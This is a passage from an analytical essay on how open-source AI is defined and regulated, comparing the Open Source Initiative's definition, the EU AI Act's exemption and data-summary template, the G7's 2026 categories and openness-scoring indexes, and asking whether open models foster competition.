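The Open Source Initiative's other replies concern what developers may lawfully publish. Privacy is the clearest case, since patients may agree to let a hospital train a diagnostic model on their scans without agreeing to have the scans put on the internet. The Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that the text and data mining exceptions in EU copyright law allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. A European developer who lawfully trains on a large collection of web pages can therefore break the law by publishing it.

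Copyright also varies between countries. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, went offline after an infringement allegation that led to litigation in the United States, but it appears to be legal to share in Japan. The Initiative asks whether a model trained on it would then be open source only in Japan, and whether the model would stop being open source when the dataset went offline. Some training methods don't produce a single dataset. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a shared model while each keeps its records on its own computers.

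These are good reasons not to pass a law forcing every developer to publish its data, but weaker reasons to call the resulting models open source. A hospital's model can be lawful, useful and worth sharing while still denying outsiders part of the freedom to study it. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, made roughly this point to ITPro in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, arguing that data that isn't freely available to everyone is not the same as open source, whatever the reason for withholding it.

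The Initiative's stronger reply is that requiring open-source AI to use only data that anyone may republish would confine it to a tiny niche, while closed competitors trained on everything. Developers who disclose their sources already run a greater risk of being sued than those who don't. Open Future, a European think tank that works on open data, agrees in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) that there isn't enough openly licensed material to train large models well, and calls the Initiative's choice pragmatic.

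But Open Future also thinks that training datasets are the component most like a source, and it would have kept "open source" for models with open data and given the Initiative's standard another name. This choice of label seems to me the central issue. People have good reason to insist on the data if they want the term to describe what a recipient can do, and good reason to accept a description of it if they want the term to describe the most a developer can lawfully release, because much of the data in this field belongs to somebody else.

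OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes openness in computing, backs the Initiative. It calls data information a sensible requirement whose exact content will evolve, and says the current text already gives the expected result for most real systems. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the requirement in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) because it asks for more than many supposedly open models provide. Amanda Brock, head of the British association OpenUK, doubts that the Initiative should be defining open-source AI at all. A year after the definition's release, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that she and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, were still unpersuaded.

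### What a downstream developer can check

The AI Act's exemption doesn't require providers to release the training data, the training code, or even detailed information about the data. Like other providers, exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content.

The European Commission published a template for the training data summary in July 2025. Providers give the amount of training data in broad ranges and name the large public datasets they used. For scraped websites, they list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content, while small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. They say whether they licensed data from rights holders, and whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. They also outline how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

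A company that builds a product on someone else's model may need more disclosure so it can check the training data for bias, copyright problems or text planted to make the model misbehave (data poisoning).

| Question about the model | Data information | AI Act summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did it learn from a particular public dataset? | Yes, all should be listed | Only if the dataset is large |
| Did it learn from a particular website? | Yes, if the listing is complete | Only if the site is among the largest sources |
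| How did the developer filter the data? | Yes, with the code to match | In outline |
| Did the questions of a standard test leak into training? | Only for data one can still obtain | No |
| Is one patient's record in the data? | No, if the records are unshareable | No |
| Could someone build a similar model? | Yes, with enough money and comparable data | No |

A small newspaper that wants to know whether a model learned from its archive should be able to find out from the listing of public data under the Open Source AI Definition. Under the Commission's template, the newspaper's domain might be too small to appear, so its absence would not show that the model hadn't learned from the archive.

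Both kinds of disclosure depend on the developer's honesty. An outsider can download the listed sources and look for problems, but pages change and disappear, and there is no way to confirm from the weights that the list is complete. Publishing the full dataset would make inspection much easier, but a developer could still leave out an embarrassing part, and only an expensive retraining might reveal the omission.

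The exemption lifts the duty to tell downstream companies the type and provenance of the training data, so they may learn less about an open-source model's training data than about a closed model's.

### The G7's four categories

On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for open AI. The G7 (2026) text distinguishes four categories, all for models released free of charge:

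| G7 category | Licence | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose or region | Weights and the code to run the model |
| Open weights AI | Open source | Weights and the code to run the model |
| Open source AI | Open source | The above, training code, and training data unless sharing it is impossible |
| Open source AI with open data | Open source | The above, with the full training data |

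The G7 ministers define "open weights" more narrowly than the ordinary term, because they require an open-source licence. Mixtral meets their definition. Meta calls Muse Spark Open an open-weight model, but its limits on hosting and use put it in the G7's "weights available" category, along with the Llama models.

To qualify for the European open-source exemption, a model only needs to be about as open as "open weights AI". A provider could therefore correctly claim the exemption for a model that would not count as open source under the French-led G7 text.

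The ministers are also stricter about data than the Open Source AI Definition. A developer may withhold data only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and must then supply data information about the missing part. The company with a million maths exercises would have to publish them. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which spent three months helping to draft the text, describes the exception as more restrictive than the one in its own definition.

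The wording leaves developers some room to avoid disclosure. The G7 doesn't say whose law decides what is impossible, and Japan, where sharing the Pile appears to be legal, is a member. A developer might also buy data under a contract that forbids resharing, then claim that sharing it is legally impossible, even though it chose to sign the contract. Trade secrecy alone doesn't seem to qualify, because a company that prefers not to publish its data could still do so.

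The G7 describes the document as a non-binding reference that does not affect national or international rules, so it changes no one's legal duties. It could still influence how officials write procurement conditions or future laws, and it gives critics official terms for describing models that are labelled as more open than they are.

### Whether the definitions will change

The European Commission published the EU Open Source Strategy a few days later, on 3 June 2026, as part of *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). The introduction presents the strategy as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers by using open-source software, and doesn't define open-source AI. Because the document is a policy communication, a definition in it couldn't change the conditions for the AI Act's exemption.

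The Initiative's own definition may be easier to change. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a conference talk that October, was announced as including news of recommendations to the Initiative's board for an updated version. The Initiative then scheduled small meetings for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh and 27 October in Barcelona, which its page *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes as a chance to contribute views on the definition's future. The meetings are under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. On 10 November, the Initiative reported that the first meeting had discussed the definition's future, and its website still listed version 1.0.

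In *Open Data For Accountability*, Harish Pillay (2025) proposed that the Open Source Initiative rename version 1.0 of its definition a "Lesser" definition, after the Lesser GPL, a software licence with weaker conditions than the main GPL. The Initiative would then write a version 2 that requires developers to publish all their training data. Adopting the G7's exception would be a smaller change, requiring developers to release only the data they lawfully could. A hospital's model could still qualify without the release of its patients' records.

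## Whether openness should be graded, and whether it earns an exemption

The G7's four categories treat some models as more open than others. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) goes further and argues against relying on any single line between open and closed. In their view, openness is composite, because a model has many parts, and graded, because a developer can publish each part fully, partly or not at all. Sorting models into open and closed discards most of this information. They think it also makes open-washing easy, since a company can publish the one component that counts, call the model open and withhold the rest.

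### Scoring a model on 14 dimensions

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse score each model on 14 equally weighted dimensions, giving 1 point for each that is open, 0.5 if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed. They base the scores only on what the developer has published. Anyone may propose a score with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews the score before it goes online.

The table applies their rules to two invented releases. A company gives away a polished model under Apache 2.0 but publishes no training data or training code. A university lab publishes all its data and code with hardly any explanation, under a licence that forbids commercial use. (Instruction tuning is the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.)

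| Dimension | What earns the full point | Company | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | All code for data processing and training | 0 | 1 |
| Base model data | All datasets open to inspection | 0 | 1 |
| Base model weights | Public weights and an open training procedure | 0.5 | 1 |
| Instruction-tuning data | All datasets open to inspection | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction-tuned weights | Public weights | 1 | 1 |
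| Code documentation | Comprehensive, for every component | 0 | 0 |
| Architecture | Full account of the design and training set-up | 0.5 | 0 |
| Preprint | Archived paper on the whole system | 0.5 | 0 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The same, after peer review | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model card | Comprehensive fact sheet on the model | 0.5 | 0 |
| Data sheet | Comprehensive fact sheet on the data | 0 | 1 |
| Software package | Versioned release in a public repository | 1 | 0 |
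| API (access for other programs) | Unrestricted online access | 1 | 0 |
| Licence | Approved open-source licence or RAIL | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** | **6** |

The company's model scores half a point higher, although only the university's model lets a researcher find out what it was trained on. If the two data dimensions and the data sheet counted double, the university's model would win by 9 to 6.5. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that other weightings are possible and suggest giving data more weight where it matters most. Even then, the company's model could get the European exemption and the university's couldn't, because the Commission rules out non-commercial licences.

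Liesenfeld and Dingemanse applied the method to 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose developers called them open, with ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed comparisons. For image generators, they replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with documentation of watermarking and documentation of the filtering of user requests. OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third published their weights and little else, and the models of Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Stable Diffusion stood out among the image generators. Outsiders could audit its training images, and found legal problems and disturbing content.

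The difference is clearest in their comparison of BloomZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, with Llama 2. Both developers called their models open source. BigScience published the training code, described the data in detail and had several papers peer-reviewed, including one on the model's carbon footprint. Meta published scripts for running Llama 2 and described its data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It also tuned the model on more than a million human comparisons of answers, which it did not release.

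Almost half of the text generators would count as open if judged by weights alone, but only a handful would if judged by instruction-tuning data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore warned that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbyists, who would push for whichever dimension is easiest to satisfy. They compared this with fair-trade coffee, where multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted a grassroots standard and diluted it.

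The paper, written in early 2024 about a near-final text of the AI Act, overstates one point. It presents the public summary of training content as a lighter duty that replaces full documentation for open-source providers, but every provider must publish one. Its prediction about lobbying was half right. The Commission's guidelines exclude Meta's terms and require more than a licence, but they don't make the exemption depend on the training data.

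### The scores in 2026

The method began in July 2023 as a public table called Opening Up ChatGPT. In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, for people who want guidance on a specific choice rather than an enormous table. The version of 27 August 2026 lists about 120 systems, apparently from most to least open.

YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, ranks first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. DeepSeek R1 is just below the middle. Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 are about two-thirds of the way down, Mistral Large 3 is lower, and Alibaba's Qwen is near the end. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton, is last, although Proton markets Lumo's code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) points out that Proton also claims to build on open-source language models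 but doesn't name them.

Some positions in the index look odd. Its news page accuses Google of starting the open-washing of language models with BERT in 2018, yet BERT ranks in the top third, far above any of Meta's Llama models. LLM360's Crystal ranks near the bottom, below Llama 4, though it seems to be the same model as CrystalCoder, which passed the Open Source Initiative's review in 2024. Either the reviewers were generous or the index's entry is incomplete, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

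A score of this kind shows what a developer has published and where to find it, but not whether the published material is accurate or whether the model is safe or lawful. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call their assessment of training data relatively superficial, partly because even the most open developers in their survey described the data instead of sharing it. The index also depends on a small team of academics and community members, according to Radboud University's *Current resources*.

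A commercial index gives similar results for the highest-scoring models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, scores each component from 0 to 3 and converts the total, out of 18, to a scale of 100. OLMo 3 and Apertus get 89 (16 points). GPT-5 nano, a closed model, still gets 6 (1 point).

Artificial Analysis' draft specification, *Openness Index V1.0*, gives 1 point of 3 to a licence that requires attribution and 2 points to one that requires no attribution but may contain other limits. The Commission would rank them the other way round, since it accepts attribution requirements and rejects most other limits, so a lawyer couldn't simply borrow the index's score.

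### The case for a pass mark

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's summary of the paper appears in a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, posted while the Initiative was still drafting its definition. Someone replying on the Initiative's behalf said that publishing degrees of openness helps open-washers. They called open source "a binary concept" and said that systems that almost qualify should be classed with all the other failures. Companies had tried open-washing before, for example with Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative in the early 2000s, because the open-source label has great market value. The AI Act's exemption makes the label even more valuable.

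The Initiative also argues in *There are no “Degrees of Open”* that openness has no degrees because people either have freedom or lack it, so no model is "80% open". OpenForum Europe adds that the real test has always been whether users have the four freedoms, and that grading openness would blur this yes-or-no question.

A pass-or-fail test works well for licences, because a hospital that isn't allowed to use a model gains nothing from the licence's other permissions. It works less well for the freedom to study a model, which depends on how much material the developer releases. The Initiative itself wrote in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that open weights allow some freedoms "only to a certain degree".

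The same article describes an experiment on OLMo in which researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A model whose developer only describes the data could meet the Initiative's definition and still not permit that experiment. Openness therefore varies by degree, and the definition reasonably draws a line somewhere along that range, but freedom being binary doesn't determine where the line should go.

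The two camps are closer than they appear in the forum exchange. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that a regulator could derive an "openness cutoff" from their scores, and the Initiative suggested in its reply that they add a pass-or-fail column to their table. Open Future disagrees with the Initiative about data, but sees the definition's main value in its clear stance on what isn't open source. The remaining dispute is mostly about which components a model must have to pass.

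### Choosing a cut-off for the law

A provider either owes the AI Office a document or doesn't, so a legal exemption needs a cut-off even if openness is graded on a fine scale. Someone has to choose that cut-off and the weights used to calculate the score. If the law set the line at 7 points out of 14, the invented company would miss it by half a point. It could make up the difference by documenting the code for running its model, without disclosing anything about the data. A total score lets easy disclosures compensate for missing ones, and a half-point that depends on a reviewer's judgement could decide whether a provider risks a fine.

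A single criterion is easier to apply but also easier to exploit, because a provider that needs only an approved licence can put it on the weights and keep everything else private. Most prominent developers withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition asks for. That doesn't show that the exemption caused the secrecy, because companies also fear copyright claims and don't want to help competitors.

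The AI Act requires providers to meet every condition on a list, so a good API can't make up for a restrictive licence. This protects better against open-washing than a total score or a licence test would. But providers have no legal reason to exceed the list, so its contents matter a great deal. Adding data information to it, or the G7's rule that developers publish whatever data they can, would address Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's main complaint without scoring.

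A law could also use tiers, lifting more duties as openness increases. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* describes a possible scale, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades systems on three levels. Each boundary would still be a cut-off, but fewer duties would depend on it than on a single threshold.

A narrower rule, excusing providers only from supplying information they had already published, might fit the Act's transparency argument best. A developer would have to describe its training data to customers unless it had already done so publicly. Nobody would need to decide whether the model was open source. But small developers would lose a simple exemption and have to compare their published material with each item on the Commission's list.

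### What openness leaves concentrated

The Act exempts open models both because they are transparent and because they help innovation and economic growth. The second reason depends partly on whether open models let new companies compete. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, doubt that they help new companies compete very much. *Nature* published a later version of their argument in 2024.

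They grant that outsiders can inspect the most open systems, use them in their own products and build on them, and that some forms of auditing become possible. They deny that this gives outsiders the resources to create a large model or run one for millions of people. They consider openness necessary for a level playing field, but far from sufficient.

Computing power is their strongest example. Training a large model is expensive, and serving it to the public can cost more. They cite a rough estimate that running ChatGPT used more computation each week than training GPT-4 had. Free weights don't reduce that cost. Even the software for using the hardware efficiently favours its owners. CUDA, the standard framework for training, is proprietary and works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's open-source alternative, Triton, also ran only on those chips at the time.

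Data is more available, but free datasets still take work to prepare. BigScience combined 498 datasets for BLOOM and filtered them partly by hand. Openness can also move value from small communities to large companies. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, refuses to simply open-source its language recordings because many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology and others would profit. It uses a licence based on guardianship.

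Much data preparation is labour that openness doesn't make cheaper. Companies hire people through commercial platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale AI to label examples, usually for low pay. Publishing a model can also bring its owner free labour, since volunteers improve it and the company can use their improvements in its products.

Development frameworks, the toolkits for building models, were already open, and Widder and colleagues think this strengthened the companies behind them. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow. Researchers who learn PyTorch produce models that Meta can easily adopt, while TensorFlow works especially well with the chips Google rents out. PyTorch moved to a foundation, but three of its four lead contributors still worked for Meta, and the fourth used to.

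Widder and colleagues also noticed that some of the loudest calls for an open-source exemption came from the large companies that open AI was supposed to threaten. This suggests that open models protect those companies from competition in models, but doesn't prove it, because a company that rents out computers benefits from cheap models whoever makes them. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) also says that openness alone is not enough, and concludes that governments should invest in public digital infrastructure.

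Apertus gives that proposal some support. A public consortium trained it on Swiss public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. In 2023, Widder and colleagues could name only one such exception to the dominance of commercial computing, the French supercomputer that trained BLOOM.

### Competition from open-weight models since 2025

Evidence since then weakens the claim that only a few large technology companies can build and deploy leading models. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, cost 20% as much as comparable models. It also describes Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, as challenging the best frontier model. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the large, established companies that Widder and colleagues had in mind.

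Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, reports that by September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. On average, open models lagged by about four months. They also accounted for eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. OpenRouter's customers compare prices and switch easily, so the figure probably overstates the share of open models in the whole market, but it is still evidence of price competition.

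Some of the concentration has merely moved. Chinese companies built seven of those eight models. In the United States, AMD and Nvidia, which sell chips, released the most new open models in 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Widder and colleagues would expect this, because every free model gives people another reason to buy hardware.

Mozilla's survey of developers also supports their point about deployment. High infrastructure or computing costs were the most common obstacle to using open models, named by 27% of respondents. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Customers of an open-weight model can take the same weights to another host, which customers of a closed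 model can't do, but the new host will also charge for computing.

The competition has come mostly from models that score poorly on openness. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence but did not publish its training data. R1's base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold, so R1 looks eligible for the European exemption. A rule that required the data would serve transparency better, but it would exclude R1 and admit OLMo and Apertus, which have put much less pressure on prices.

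R1's success doesn't show that the exemption promotes competition either. DeepSeek released the model seven months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so there was not yet any paperwork to be exempt from.
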